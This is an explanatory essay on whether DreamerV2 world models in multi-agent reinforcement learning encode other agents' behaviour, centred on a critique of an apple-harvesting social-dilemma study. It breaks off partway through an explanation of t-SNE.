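# Whether world models encode the behaviour of other agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

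## What a world model learns when other agents share the environment

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent learns to act by trial and error. At each time step, it receives an observation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, two or more agents share an environment, and what happens to each depends partly on what the others do.

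A world model is a learned model that predicts future observations or states, usually given the agent's own actions. Some agents learn one and use it for planning or practice. A model-free agent learns to act without being trained to predict the environment. As Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, it can find the best policy without learning how actions change the state or produce reward. When other agents are present, a world model must in some sense predict them to predict well. But it can predict the next observation correctly for several different reasons, and only some of them involve having learned how another agent behaves.

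Even when an agent is alone in its environment, an observation rarely shows everything. A single frame of a ball game shows where the ball is but not which way it is flying. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) use the usual formal description in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, where a hidden state changes with the agent's actions and each image depends on that state but reveals only part of it. The agent has to infer the rest from its past observations and actions. Other agents add to what is hidden. Wang and Zhang (2025) point out in *GenAI-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning towards Distributed Agent Intelligence* that an agent cannot directly observe what the others currently see, believe or intend.

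### The Dreamer architecture

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a world model from images and then train their policy inside it. Its core, the recurrent state-space model, comes from PlaNet, the planning agent that Hafner and colleagues presented in 2018. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) describes DreamerV2, the version most relevant here, which both agents in the apple-patch experiment use.

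At every time step $t$, DreamerV2 first updates its memory. A recurrent network, meaning one that feeds its own earlier output back in, computes a vector $h_t$ from the previous memory, the previous random latent state $z_{t-1}$ and the agent's previous action $a_{t-1}$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

Then the encoder takes the new image $x_t$ together with $h_t$ and produces a set of probabilities, from which the program draws the random latent state:

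$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

In DreamerV2, $z_t$ is a list of categorical variables, each of which takes one of a fixed number of values. Concatenating $h_t$ and $z_t$ gives the latent state, a vector that summarises the network's observations so far.

Nothing up to this point predicts anything. Prediction comes from another network, the transition predictor, which has to guess the random latent state from the memory alone, before any image arrives:

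$$\hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

Training penalises the distance between this guess and the distribution over $z_t$ that the encoder produces after processing the image. The penalty pulls the guess towards the encoder's distribution. It also pulls the encoder's distribution towards the guess, which discourages the model from storing information in $z_t$ that it could not have predicted. DreamerV2 makes the first pull stronger than the second.

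Three output networks, or heads, take the latent state as input. The decoder reconstructs the image, the reward head predicts the reward, and a third head predicts whether the episode continues. Training adjusts all of these parts together, using 50-step sequences sampled at random from a growing store of past experience.

Hafner and colleagues gave PlaNet's world model both a memory and a random part because a purely deterministic model cannot represent several possible futures, and a purely random one has trouble remembering anything over many steps. Another agent's next choice is often uncertain, so a world model needs the random part to represent the possibilities. It also needs the memory, because evidence about what kind of agent the other is builds up over time.

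The policy then learns from imagined rollouts, which are sequences of future states that a world model generates by feeding its own predictions back in, without contact with the real environment. DreamerV2 starts each rollout from a latent state that occurred in real experience. At each of 15 steps, a policy network called the actor picks an action, the transition predictor draws the next latent state, and the reward head predicts the reward. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow after the last step. The rollouts don't need images, so a single graphics processor can run 2,500 of them in parallel. Other agents appear in these rollouts only to the extent that the predicted latent states represent them.

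Researchers can use the decoder to view a rollout. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, which introduced DreamerV3, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) give the model 5 frames of a scene and the full sequence of the agent's actions, and have it generate the next 45 frames with no further images.

Two details of DreamerV2's training affect what it is likely to learn about other agents. First, the world model stays fixed while the actor and critic learn, so any information about another agent in the latent state is there because it helped to predict images, rewards or the end of the episode, not because it was useful to the policy. Second, the image error weights all pixels equally. In a 64-by-64-pixel image, a figure four pixels square fills 16 of the 4,096 pixels, or about 0.4%. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to predict the figure accurately, although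 once the model has learned a static background, moving figures may account for most of the remaining error.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the recurrent state-space model as a common structure for latent world models, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes DreamerV3 as representative of its kind. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, the newest model in the family. Dreamer 4 replaces the recurrent network with a transformer and learns from recorded Minecraft video, but it still uses imagined rollouts to improve its policy.

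### How the other agent's policy ends up inside the dynamics

This architecture has no component specifically for other agents. The simplest way to use it in a multi-agent environment is to leave it unchanged, so that each agent treats the others as part of the environment and learns only from its own observations. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) calls such agents by their standard name, independent learners. Deriving what their world models learn is easiest if each agent sees the full state.

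Call the state $s$. Our agent takes action $a$, the other agent takes action $b$ at the same moment, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a, b)$. The other agent picks $b$ with probability $\pi(b \mid s)$. The agent's records contain $s$, $a$ and $s'$, but not $b$. Training fits a model $\hat{p}(s' \mid s, a)$ by making the recorded outcomes as probable as possible, and with enough data and a large enough network, the best fit is simply the true frequency with which $s'$ follows $s$ and $a$. One can split that frequency up by what the other agent did:

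$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b P(b \mid s, a)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

Both agents choose at the same moment and on the basis of $s$ alone, so knowing $a$ adds nothing to what $s$ already reveals about $b$. Hence $P(b \mid s, a) = \pi(b \mid s)$, and the best model is

$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

The predicted next state is the sum of the true transitions for each of the other agent's possible actions, weighted by the probability of that action. The learned dynamics therefore include the other agent's policy, $\pi$. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the same sum for self-play, where an agent trains against a copy of itself, so $\pi$ is its own policy applied from the other side of the board.

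Suppose there are two apples, and in a given state the other agent goes to the left one 70% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. If movement is reliable, the sum has two terms, and the best prediction assigns probability 0.7 to the other agent being at the left apple and 0.3 to it being at the right apple.

If the model must predict a single image, that image is blurred. DreamerV2's decoder outputs an average image, and its training error amounts to squared error per pixel. Suppose a pixel at the left apple has value 1 if the other agent is there, which happens with probability 0.7, and 0 if not. The prediction $m$ that minimises the expected error, $0.7(1-m)^2 + 0.3m^2$, is $m = 0.7$. The image with the lowest expected error therefore shows the agent at 70% strength on the left and 30% strength on the right.

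Images decoded from a real Dreamer model need not be blurred like this, because the random latent state can encode the other agent's choice. Each draw of $\hat{z}_t$ then decodes into a sharp image, and about seven draws in ten show the agent on the left. Encoding the choice adds about 0.61 nats (a unit of information, here $-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3$) to the penalty described above each time the other agent chooses. Whether the model learns to do this depends on how much it reduces image and reward error. The predictions have the same content in both cases, since averaging the sharp images reproduces the 70/30 blur.

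If a machine on rails replaced the other agent, and a weighted coin sent it left 70% of the time and right otherwise, the training data would have the same statistics, so the best model would be the same. Nothing in the model's prediction for this state would show that the moving object is an agent. A model can therefore predict another agent's movements accurately without having a separate representation of agents.

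The derivation has the same form under partial observation. In Murphy's version, the agent's history of observations replaces $s$, and the sum runs over the possible hidden states as well as the others' possible actions. The history is then evidence about both the hidden state and what the other agents will do. Murphy notes that a designer can have the agent learn from this "collapsed" stream, with the others merged into the environment, or learn the true transitions and the other agents' policies separately. An unmodified Dreamer agent learns from the collapsed stream.

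### When the others are still learning

The dynamics a world model learns include the other agents' policies, so they are stable only while those policies are. If every other agent keeps its policy fixed, the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem, as *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out. This holds even if a fixed policy is random, because the probabilities of its actions, such as a 70/30 split between two options, don't change.

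In multi-agent training, though, the other agents usually learn too. The transition function $T$ stays fixed while $\pi$ changes, so their sum changes with $\pi$. This is called non-stationarity. If the other agent learns that the left apple is usually contested and cuts its visits there from 70% to 40%, a model that was exactly right becomes wrong, although the rules of the game haven't changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) observes that an agent's expected reward may also rise or fall while both the game and its own policy stay the same. This drift can't be averaged away as noise because, according to *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it comes from the structured learning process of the other agents.

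A store of past experience makes this worse. If half the stored episodes date from the 70% period and half from the 40% period, the best fit to the store is 55%, which describes neither the old policy nor the new one. In *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Deihim, Alonso and Apostolopoulou (2025) respond by training their world model mostly on recent episodes, with weights that decay exponentially with age. They also see an advantage in having a world model here, because once it has learned the other agents' current behaviour, it can start from an old situation and simulate how it would unfold now.

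Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning algorithms into five categories by how they deal with changing opponents, from "ignore" through "forget", "respond to target models" and "learn models" to "theory of mind". An unmodified Dreamer agent belongs under "ignore" because its designers did not account for opponents. But the categories describe how an algorithm is designed, and a recurrent network with enough memory may learn more about its opponents than it was designed to.

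### Centralised and decentralised world models

Researchers who build world models for several agents have to decide how much information to give each model. A centralised model takes in the observations and actions of all agents and predicts how the whole scene develops. A decentralised model predicts one agent's future observations from that agent's own history and actions.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) make the usual argument in *Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models* that a centralised model captures how the agents depend on one another but scales badly, while a decentralised one scales well but suffers from non-stationarity. The number of joint actions illustrates the scaling problem. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 combinations and eight have 390,625.

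MARIE is a hybrid of centralised and decentralised designs. One shared transformer predicts each agent's observations separately. Before each step, an extra module condenses the observations and actions of all agents into one summary per agent and adds it to that agent's input. Deihim and colleagues also class MARIE as a hybrid, and they list MAMBA, an extension of DreamerV2 to several agents, as centralised. Deihim and colleagues' own model is decentralised. It uses only one agent's information and has a dedicated module that predicts what the teammates will do.

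A centralised model receives the other agents' actions $b$ as an input, so it can learn $T(s' \mid s, a, b)$ directly without learning their policy $\pi$. In MARIE's imagined rollouts, the agents' actual policies supply the actions at every step, so realistic teammate behaviour is weak evidence that the world model encodes that behaviour. The same is true of any model that receives all players' actions, such as a Rocket League world model that represents each player's actions. A decentralised model has to capture $\pi$ somewhere in its learned dynamics to predict well, but $\pi$ is mixed with the rest of the dynamics.

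### Five things "encodes the behaviour of other agents" can mean

The phrase covers at least five different claims. The table lists each claim with one consequence that a researcher could observe in the two-apple setting. "Other agent" means any other decision-maker in the environment, usually called a "partner" in cooperative tasks.

| Claim | What it asserts | What one should then observe |
|---|---|---|
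| Location claim | The model represents where the other agent is now. | A researcher can recover the other agent's current position from the latent state. |
| Habit claim | The model predicts what agents met in training usually do next in such a situation. | Over many similar situations, the predicted share of left turns matches the real share. |
| Partner-specific claim | The model's prediction changes with evidence about which particular agent it is facing. | With the same scene in view, the prediction differs after a history of left turns and after a history of right turns. |
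| Response claim | The model predicts how the other agent would act differently if the agent itself acted differently. | Changing only the agent's own planned actions changes the other agent's predicted path, and the real agent changes its path in the same way. |
| Goal claim | The model represents what the other agent wants or believes, so that its predictions hold in new situations. | With the apples in places where they never were in training, the model still predicts a walk to the apples. |

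A world model can encode where the other agent is and little else. For example, it could track the agent's position and always predict that the agent will keep moving in a straight line, without encoding anything about apples.

Two different populations of partners could produce the 70/30 figure. In one, every partner chooses left with probability 0.7 each time. In the other, 70% of partners always go left and 30% always go right. The best prediction for a new partner is 70/30 in both populations. After one observed choice, it stays at 70/30 in the first but becomes certain in the second. A model without memory would predict 70/30 throughout, which captures the habits of both populations but not the particular partner in the second. DreamerV2's recurrent memory could in principle do better, but it is trained on 50-step sequences, so training does little to teach it to retain evidence about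 a partner for longer than that.

The response claim is the easiest to accept by mistake. In the derivation above, the two agents move simultaneously, so the other agent can react to $a$ only in the next step, when it acts on the state $s'$ that $a$ helped to produce. A model that captured the other agent's habits accurately in every state would therefore also predict its responses correctly, by chaining predictions. Few models are that accurate in every state. If the agent does something it rarely did in training, the rollout soon reaches states for which the model has hardly any data, and these are the states where we would most like to know how the other agent would respond.

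A model can also predict a response that does not exist. Suppose the learner's habits also changed over the course of the mixed experience. In the early half, the learner went left 80% of the time and the other agent 70%. In the late half, the learner went left 20% of the time and the other agent 40%. Neither agent's choice affected the other's in either half. Yet over the whole store, the other agent went left in 64% of the cases where the learner did, and in 46% of the cases where the learner went right. Unless the history shows which period an episode comes from, a model that fits these data will change its forecast of the other agent when a researcher changes the learner's action, because that action is evidence of the period. The table therefore also requires that the real agent change its path in the same way.

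Tests on situations covered by training cannot show whether a world model represents another agent's goal or only its habits, because "it wants apples" and "in these states it goes there" give the same forecasts. The forecasts differ only in situations that training did not cover. Even then, a correct forecast is not conclusive, since a habit such as "it moves towards the nearest red thing" may carry over without the model representing what the agent wants.

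Researchers often test these claims with two kinds of tool. One is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to read one fact, such as the other agent's position, from the latent state of a network whose weights are frozen. If the probe works on episodes it was not trained on, the latent state contains the fact in a form that a simple model can extract, though the network may not use it.

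An intervention is a deliberate change to an input, a latent state or another agent that a researcher makes to see its effects. It can show that one thing depends on another, whereas a probe can only show that the information is present. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, therefore gives sensitivity to interventions more weight than the ability to produce a rollout when distinguishing a world model from a generic predictor.

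## The apple-patch experiment with two DreamerV2 agents

Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo (2023), in *Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two DreamerV2 agents to harvest apples from the same patch. They concluded that each agent's world model had encoded the other agent's behaviour. Their evidence was the agents' scores, some images decoded from imagined rollouts and a two-dimensional map of latent states. They did not check the conclusion with a probe or an intervention.

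### Social dilemmas and common-pool resources

In a social dilemma, a group would do best if its members cooperated, but each member has a reason to act selfishly. Ríos and colleagues give global warming and pandemic preparedness as examples. Game theorists traditionally reduce such a dilemma to a table of payoffs, where each player chooses once between cooperating and defecting. Simulations that resemble video games restore two features missing from the table. The dilemma lasts for many time steps, so cooperation is a property of a whole policy rather than of a single action, and each agent sees only part of what is going on.

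The apple patch is a common-pool resource, meaning that several parties use it at the same time and none can exclude the others. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, in *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model of Common-Pool Resource Appropriation* (2017), give fisheries, grazing pastures and irrigation systems as real examples. Whatever one party takes is unavailable to the others, and the stock recovers slowly or not at all. A party that takes less bears the whole loss, while everyone shares the benefit. Game-theoretic models therefore predict that self-interested users will generally exhaust the resource. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons, though Perolat and colleagues point out that human societies sometimes avoid it.

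### One patch, two agents and a beam

Ríos and colleagues built their game with Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games that Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. The suite is designed to test how trained agents cope with co-players they have never met. A researcher trains agents in a game's physical setting, the "substrate", and then puts them in the same setting with a "background population" of unfamiliar agents. For the agents under test, the policies of the background population become part of the transition and reward functions, just as $\pi$ became part of the dynamics in the derivation above. Ríos and colleagues did not run this kind of test, and the scores they report come from agents playing alongside the partners they trained with.

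Their game closely resembles Commons Harvest, one of the Melting Pot substrates. An agent receives a reward for each apple it eats, and an eaten apple may grow back. The probability of regrowth at each step is proportional to the number of uneaten apples within a fixed radius, so once the agents have eaten the last apple in the patch, no more will grow there. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the radius is two cells and each apple is worth 1.

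*SocialJax* (2025), a later suite with its own version of the open Commons Harvest map, includes a test that mixes cooperative agents with selfish ones. In that test, a single defector severely reduced what the other players earned.

Each agent can also fire a beam that removes the other from the game for a while. The documentation of meltingpot-pz's *Commons Harvest*, a port of the original game, lists firing as one of eight actions. Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski, who worked on common-pool resources at the AI Safety Camp, describe violence as a simple way to limit overuse, because it lowers the number of harvesters. A patch with two agents can therefore survive because both hold back, or because one keeps removing the other with the beam.

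Each agent learns from raw images of a small part of the grid centred on itself, so the other agent is often out of view. To make the game harder, Ríos and colleagues set a lower regrowth probability than earlier studies had used and provided fewer apples per agent.

### Training and scores

Ríos and colleagues compared DreamerV2 with two model-free algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) improves a policy using experience the current policy has just gathered, then discards it. Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN (R2D2) stores past experience and replays it to learn how much reward each action is likely to lead to. All agents learned independently, and each population trained for 2,000 episodes. The settings came from the original publications or the software libraries used.

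The measure of success was the population's efficiency. For $N$ agents, where agent $i$ collects a total reward of $R_i$ in an episode,

$$\text{Efficiency} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i}{N}$$

Efficiency is the average harvest per agent, which Leibo and colleagues call per-capita return. Suppose each apple is worth 1 and a patch starts with 12. If two greedy agents strip it at once, one eating 7 apples and the other 5, their efficiency is $(7+5)/2 = 6$, however long the episode lasts. If two patient agents keep the patch alive and eat 30 apples each, their efficiency is 30. It is also 30 if one agent eats 58 and the other 2, perhaps because the first keeps removing the second with its beam, so efficiency measures how productive the patch was but not whether the agents cooperated.

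The DreamerV2 agents clearly outperformed both model-free populations. PPO and R2D2 agents kept exhausting the patch, while the DreamerV2 agents learned to harvest it sustainably. In videos published with the paper, DreamerV2 agents wait beside the last apple until others have grown back. Ríos and colleagues present the scores as learning curves, averaged over several training runs, with the expected score of random agents for comparison. They don't report how evenly the two agents shared the harvest or how often they used the beam, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from mutual restraint.

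### Two ways of looking inside the world model

For the first inspection, Ríos and colleagues chose an initial observation, had a trained agent's world model generate a sequence of future states from it, and decoded the final state into an image. They show the initial and final images for three kinds of starting observation: one with many apples in the patch, one with few, and one where the agent is interacting with the other agent.

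Rollouts that start with more apples lead to predicted images with more apples. Some predicted images show the other agent in the middle of the map, eating. The other agent usually appears as a blur across several neighbouring cells, which Ríos and colleagues interpret as the model's uncertainty about what it will do. In rollouts that begin with an interaction, a yellow area in front of the agent shows it firing its beam.

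Ríos and colleagues conclude from these images that "DreamerV2 excels at modeling other agents' intentions", which is a goal claim, the most demanding of the five. They also take the predicted attacks as proof that the model "understands that it is beneficial to reduce the effective population".

That second conclusion depends on how the agent's actions were chosen during the rollouts. A rollout needs an action from the agent at every step, and although Ríos and colleagues link to their source code, they don't explain in the paper what supplied those actions. In a later study by the same group, *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025), the agent's policy network chose the actions in 50-step rollouts. If the 2023 rollouts worked the same way, the decision to attack came from the policy, and the world model only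 had to predict what would happen once the agent fired. It could do that without representing any benefit of having fewer rivals.

The second inspection used t-SNE, a method that places points with many coordinates on a flat map and tries to keep close neighbours close. Ríos and colleagues applied it to many latent states from a trained agent and coloured each point by its value, the total future reward the agent expected from that state. States with similar values ended up near one another. So did states that were alike in how many apples they contained and whether the other agent was present. One group of low-value states, near the top of the map, came from moments when the agents interacted. Ríos and colleagues suggest that the danger of being close to the other agent, the scarcity of apples and direct attacks may explain the low values.

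To make their map in the 2025 study, Fonseca and colleagues flattened 20,000 random latent states, each a 32-by-32 grid of numbers, into lists of 1,024 numbers and ran t-SNE on them. They left out the recurrent memory $h_t$, where a DreamerV2 agent would have to accumulate evidence about a particular partner. Ríos and colleagues do not specify whether their map included $h_t$.

Ríos and colleagues did not measure accuracy in either inspection. They did not continue the real game from the same starting points to compare the other agent's actual path with the predicted one. They also don't state how many rollouts they examined, or in what share of them the other agent went for the apples, so a reader can't tell whether the published images are typical.

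Even so, they write in the paper's abstract that the inspections "confirm" that each world model can encode information about the other agent's actions. They also write there that world models "facilitate" complex coordinated behaviour, while the abstract on the workshop's page calls them "crucial" for it.

### Does a better harvest require a model of the other agent?

Ríos and colleagues also connect the scores to the inspections, arguing that understanding both the environment and the other agents' intentions was crucial for the coordinated behaviour that emerged. An agent can solve this game without knowing much about the other agent, though their reasoning seems natural because the game is a social dilemma and only the agents with world models solved it.

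Take the moment when a single apple is left. The following numbers are invented, apart from the discount factor, which comes from Fonseca and colleagues' DreamerV2 settings. Suppose that a lone apple grows a neighbour with probability 2% per step, and that the two agents each get half of the new apples. An agent that waits can then expect 0.01 apples per step. With a discount factor of 0.995, an apple that arrives $k$ steps from now counts for $0.995^k$ of an apple today. If neither agent ever eats the last apple, waiting is worth

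$$0.01 \times (0.995 + 0.995^2 + 0.995^3 + \dots) = 0.01 \times 199 = 1.99$$

Eating the last apple earns a reward of 1 and no further reward, so waiting is the better choice. An agent could work this out from the regrowth rate and its usual share of the new apples, without knowing what the other agent wants or even that it exists.

The other agent does matter if it might eat the last apple. Suppose it does so with probability 1% per step. Each future apple arrives only if the last apple has survived until then, so the factor 0.995 becomes $0.995 \times 0.99 \approx 0.985$. The value of waiting falls to about 0.66, and the agent should eat the apple immediately. In this example, the best choice changes once the risk passes roughly 0.5% per step.

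A successful agent may therefore need to have learned something about its partner's habits, but only how often the last apple in a patch disappears. This is much weaker knowledge than a representation of the other agent's intentions. In this example, a world model that treated the losses as apples rotting at random would lead to the same action.

### Learning more from the same number of episodes

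The gap in scores also has a simpler possible explanation. All the populations trained for 2,000 episodes, but DreamerV2 gets much more practice from each episode because its policy learns from imagined rollouts. A model-free agent has to discover in the real game that waiting brings more reward. If it nearly always eats the last apple, it almost never sees what happens when it waits. *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2022) describes a similar difficulty in a related task, where an agent must decide when to leave a shrinking food supply. A model-free learner may need to try leaving at different stages of depletion many times.

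DreamerV2 can practise the same situation many times. In a 15-step rollout, a lone apple with a 2% chance of growing a neighbour at each step does so about 26% of the time if nobody eats it. If the agent generates 2,500 rollouts in one batch and only 1% of them start with a lone apple, it still gets 25 rollouts from this situation, and in six or seven of them an apple would regrow if the agent waited. The world model must first have learned the regrowth rule, but it can learn that from any moment when a few apples were left uneaten.

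A comparison in *CoDreamer* (Toledo and Prorok, 2024) supports this explanation. Toledo and Prorok trained DreamerV3 agents as independent learners, a version they call IDreamer, and compared them with IPPO, a model-free baseline in which each agent learns independently with PPO. The IDreamer agents shared network weights to speed up training but did not communicate.

Toledo and Prorok tested IDreamer and IPPO on four Melting Pot tasks: Daycare, Cooperative Mining and two versions of Collaborative Cooking. All agents received the same reward, the sum of their individual rewards, so there was no social dilemma to solve. IDreamer did far better than IPPO, which never scored above 0.1 out of a maximum of 1. Toledo and Prorok attribute IPPO's failure to limited data, arguing that 500,000 steps were too few for it to learn both to interpret the images and to find a good strategy.

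IDreamer also did better than IPPO on three tasks in another simulator, where agents receive short lists of numbers instead of images, but Toledo and Prorok describe the improvements as relatively marginal. Small improvements would make sense if much of the Melting Pot gap came from having to learn from images. The comparison is loose, however, because Toledo and Prorok suspect that agents in these three tasks depend little on each other, so a better model of the other agents would not have helped much either.

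Toledo and Prorok's most useful result for this question comes from a small artificial game. Each of four agents holds a number between 0 and 1 and has to guess a target. For an agent with neighbours, the target depends 30% on its own number and 70% on the average of its neighbours' numbers, which it can't see. An independent world model cannot represent this game accurately because its input doesn't include the neighbours' numbers. IDreamer nevertheless outperformed IPPO. Toledo and Prorok guess that it learned to do well when an agent had no neighbours, and they add that IPPO might have found the same policy with a recurrent memory.

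In the same game, Toledo and Prorok's CoDreamer, in which the world models exchange messages, predicted much more accurately and played almost perfectly. They acknowledge that the game is very simple, but the experiment shows that an independent Dreamer agent can beat a model-free one even when it poorly predicts the parts of the environment that depend on other agents.

### The same advantage without another agent

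If modelling the other agent explained DreamerV2's lead in the apple patch, the lead should shrink or disappear when the agent forages alone. Fonseca and colleagues' 2025 study comes close to testing this, although they designed it to answer a different question. They adapted Commons Harvest into a game with one agent and two patches. The reward for staying in a patch declines with each step, so the agent has to decide when to walk to the other. They trained DreamerV2, PPO and R2D2 for 1.5 million steps, or 1,000 episodes, without tuning their settings.

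DreamerV2 ranked first, as it had in 2023. It learned fastest and finished with higher scores than PPO on all four maps, while R2D2 showed no sign of learning. Fonseca and colleagues also used the marginal value theorem from ecology to calculate the best time to leave a patch. Under this theorem, an animal should move on when its current rate of gain falls below the average for the whole environment. DreamerV2's typical stay was close to the optimum, though usually somewhat too long, while PPO stayed far too long on every map.

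No other agent took part, so DreamerV2's advantage in the single-agent game cannot have come from social understanding. Knowing when to leave a declining patch is a different skill from keeping a shared one alive, so a model of the other agent may still have given DreamerV2 some extra help in the 2023 two-agent game. But DreamerV2 should be expected to have a large advantage over PPO and R2D2 in this kind of foraging game even without such a model, so its advantage in the two-agent game is only weak evidence of social understanding.

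Model-free agents can also learn to preserve a shared resource. A NeurIPS reviewer summarised the 2017 study by Perolat and colleagues as showing how independent learners can come to avoid the tragedy of the commons. Those learners had no world models, but their environment was easier than the one Ríos and colleagues built, so the result doesn't mean that PPO or R2D2 would have succeeded in the apple patch with more training.

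In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) returned to a game with two agents and one tree, this time with 16 apples and a full view of the grid. Instead of adding a world model, they changed the reward. They ranked 500 recordings of random play by how well the group coped when some apples disappeared, then inferred a reward function from the ranking. PPO agents trained on a mixture of this reward and their own apple harvest ate the last apple in 13.2% of test episodes, far less often than PPO agents trained on the ordinary reward.

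The new reward favoured states with plenty of apples near the agents, so the agents needed less foresight to avoid eating them all. But agents with the ordinary reward did not always run out of apples either. In a larger game with four agents and three trees, standard PPO agents ate the last apple in 25 of 50 episodes, compared with 6 of 50 for agents with the mixed reward and all 50 for random agents.

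### What the scores do support

The scores are still some evidence that the world model had learned the partner's habit of leaving the last apple alone, at least in the crude statistical form described above. DreamerV2's policy learns only from imagined rollouts, so if the rollouts had been badly wrong about what happens to a lone apple, the agents would probably not have learned to wait for it to regrow. The other agent was present during training, so its behaviour affected what happened to a lone apple. The scores don't show that the model kept track of the partner, distinguished it from other possible partners, or represented its goals.

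Ríos and colleagues could have tested the role of social information more directly by training another pair of DreamerV2 agents with each agent erased from the other's images. If those agents had harvested just as well, seeing the other agent would not have been necessary for success. If they had exhausted the patch, the case for social modelling would have been stronger, though the original pair might also have done better because they could see each other and dodge the beam.

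The group's later papers do not measure how accurately a Dreamer model predicts another agent, so the claim about the apple patch still depends mainly on the decoded images and the map. Mosquera and colleagues, whose team includes all three people who wrote the 2023 paper, placed agents built on large language models in Commons Harvest. They found that the agents were inclined to cooperate but showed no clear understanding of how to do so effectively. Fonseca and colleagues studied a lone forager and left foraging with several agents to future work, and Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used no world models.

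## What the apple-patch pictures can and cannot show

Ríos and colleagues may well be right that the blur around the other agent in their decoded images reflects the model's uncertainty about that agent's next moves. But a good model would be uncertain about anything that moves unpredictably, including an object with no habits.

Suppose the other agent is in a corridor and at each step moves one cell left with probability 0.6, stays put with probability 0.2 or moves one cell right with probability 0.2, perhaps because there are apples on the left. A random walker would take each option with probability 1/3. After 15 steps, the correct forecast for the random walker is a blur centred on its starting cell, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 cells. The correct forecast for the agent that favours the left is a blur centred six cells further left, with a standard deviation of about 3.1 cells.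 The two blurs are almost equally wide, so we have to judge whether the model has learned the agent's habit by the blur's position rather than its width.

The other agent's position in the predicted images can also be misleading. Some of the images show it in the middle of the map, eating apples. Both agents presumably spend much of their time around the only patch, so a model that no longer tracked the other agent, and placed it where agents usually are, would also put it there. A researcher could rule this out by starting rollouts with the other agent at different distances from the apples and checking that it takes longer to arrive from further away.

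The blur within a single image is also odd, since each sample of DreamerV2's random latent state could have determined where the other agent went. It suggests that the latent state did not specify the other agent's position, or that the decoder drew the agent badly because drawing a small figure well barely lowers the training loss. If the latent state did not specify the position, the policy had no definite partner to respond to in those rollouts either. Decoding 100 rollouts from the same starting observation would help show whether the model represents distinct possible positions, since a model that does should produce sharp figures in different places.

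### The predicted attack

The images of the beam are even weaker evidence, because the decision to fire may well have come from the policy rather than the world model. Ríos and colleagues nevertheless write that the predicted trajectories show the other agents to be "a threat that must be attacked".

If the world model has learned that removing a rival is beneficial, the benefit should appear in the reward head's predictions and the critic's value estimates. A researcher could check this by running two sets of rollouts from the same latent state, one with a shot that hits the other agent and one with a harmless action. Higher predicted rewards after the hit would show that the world model had learned that harvests improve when the other agent is away, though it could have learned this regularity without representing why.

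### Chosen frames and a changing partner

Ríos and colleagues began their rollouts from what they call "key initial observations". Choosing examples by hand can make a poor model look good, although nothing suggests that they picked flattering images. If a model puts the other agent in the right place in only 30% of rollouts, someone who looks through ten independent rollouts has a 97% chance of finding at least one good illustration, since $1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$. Even without selection, a few successes are weak evidence, because a model that is right 37% of the time has a 5% chance of being right three times in a row.

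It is also unclear which version of the other agent the images depict, because DreamerV2's replay buffer mixes experience of old and new versions. Early in training, the other agent probably ate every apple in the patch, whereas the trained agents wait beside the last one. A predicted image of the other agent eating might be a good forecast of its early behaviour, a bad forecast of its later behaviour, or a mixture of the two.

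Training mostly on recent episodes, as Deihim and colleagues do, may not fully solve this problem. Their system's performance sometimes dipped during training before recovering, and they suspect that the world model had temporarily fallen behind the agents' changing policies. For the apple patch, a researcher could find out whether the world model lags behind the partner by saving copies of the partner at different points in training, recording new games with each copy, and checking which copy's moves the model predicts best.

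### How t-SNE arranges points on a map

The other inspection was a t-SNE map of latent states. To read such a map, one needs to know what the method preserves. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, describe a procedure that first turns distances into probabilities. For each data point $x_i$, it places a bell curve over the point and computes how likely $x_i$ would be to pick each other point $x_j$ as its neighbour:

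$$p_{j\mid i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

The width of the curve, $\sigma_i$, differs from point to point. The user chooses a number called the perplexity, and the program adjusts each width until the point's neighbour probabilities have that perplexity:

$$\text{Perplexity} = 2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_j p_{j\mid i}\log_2 p_{j\mid i}$$

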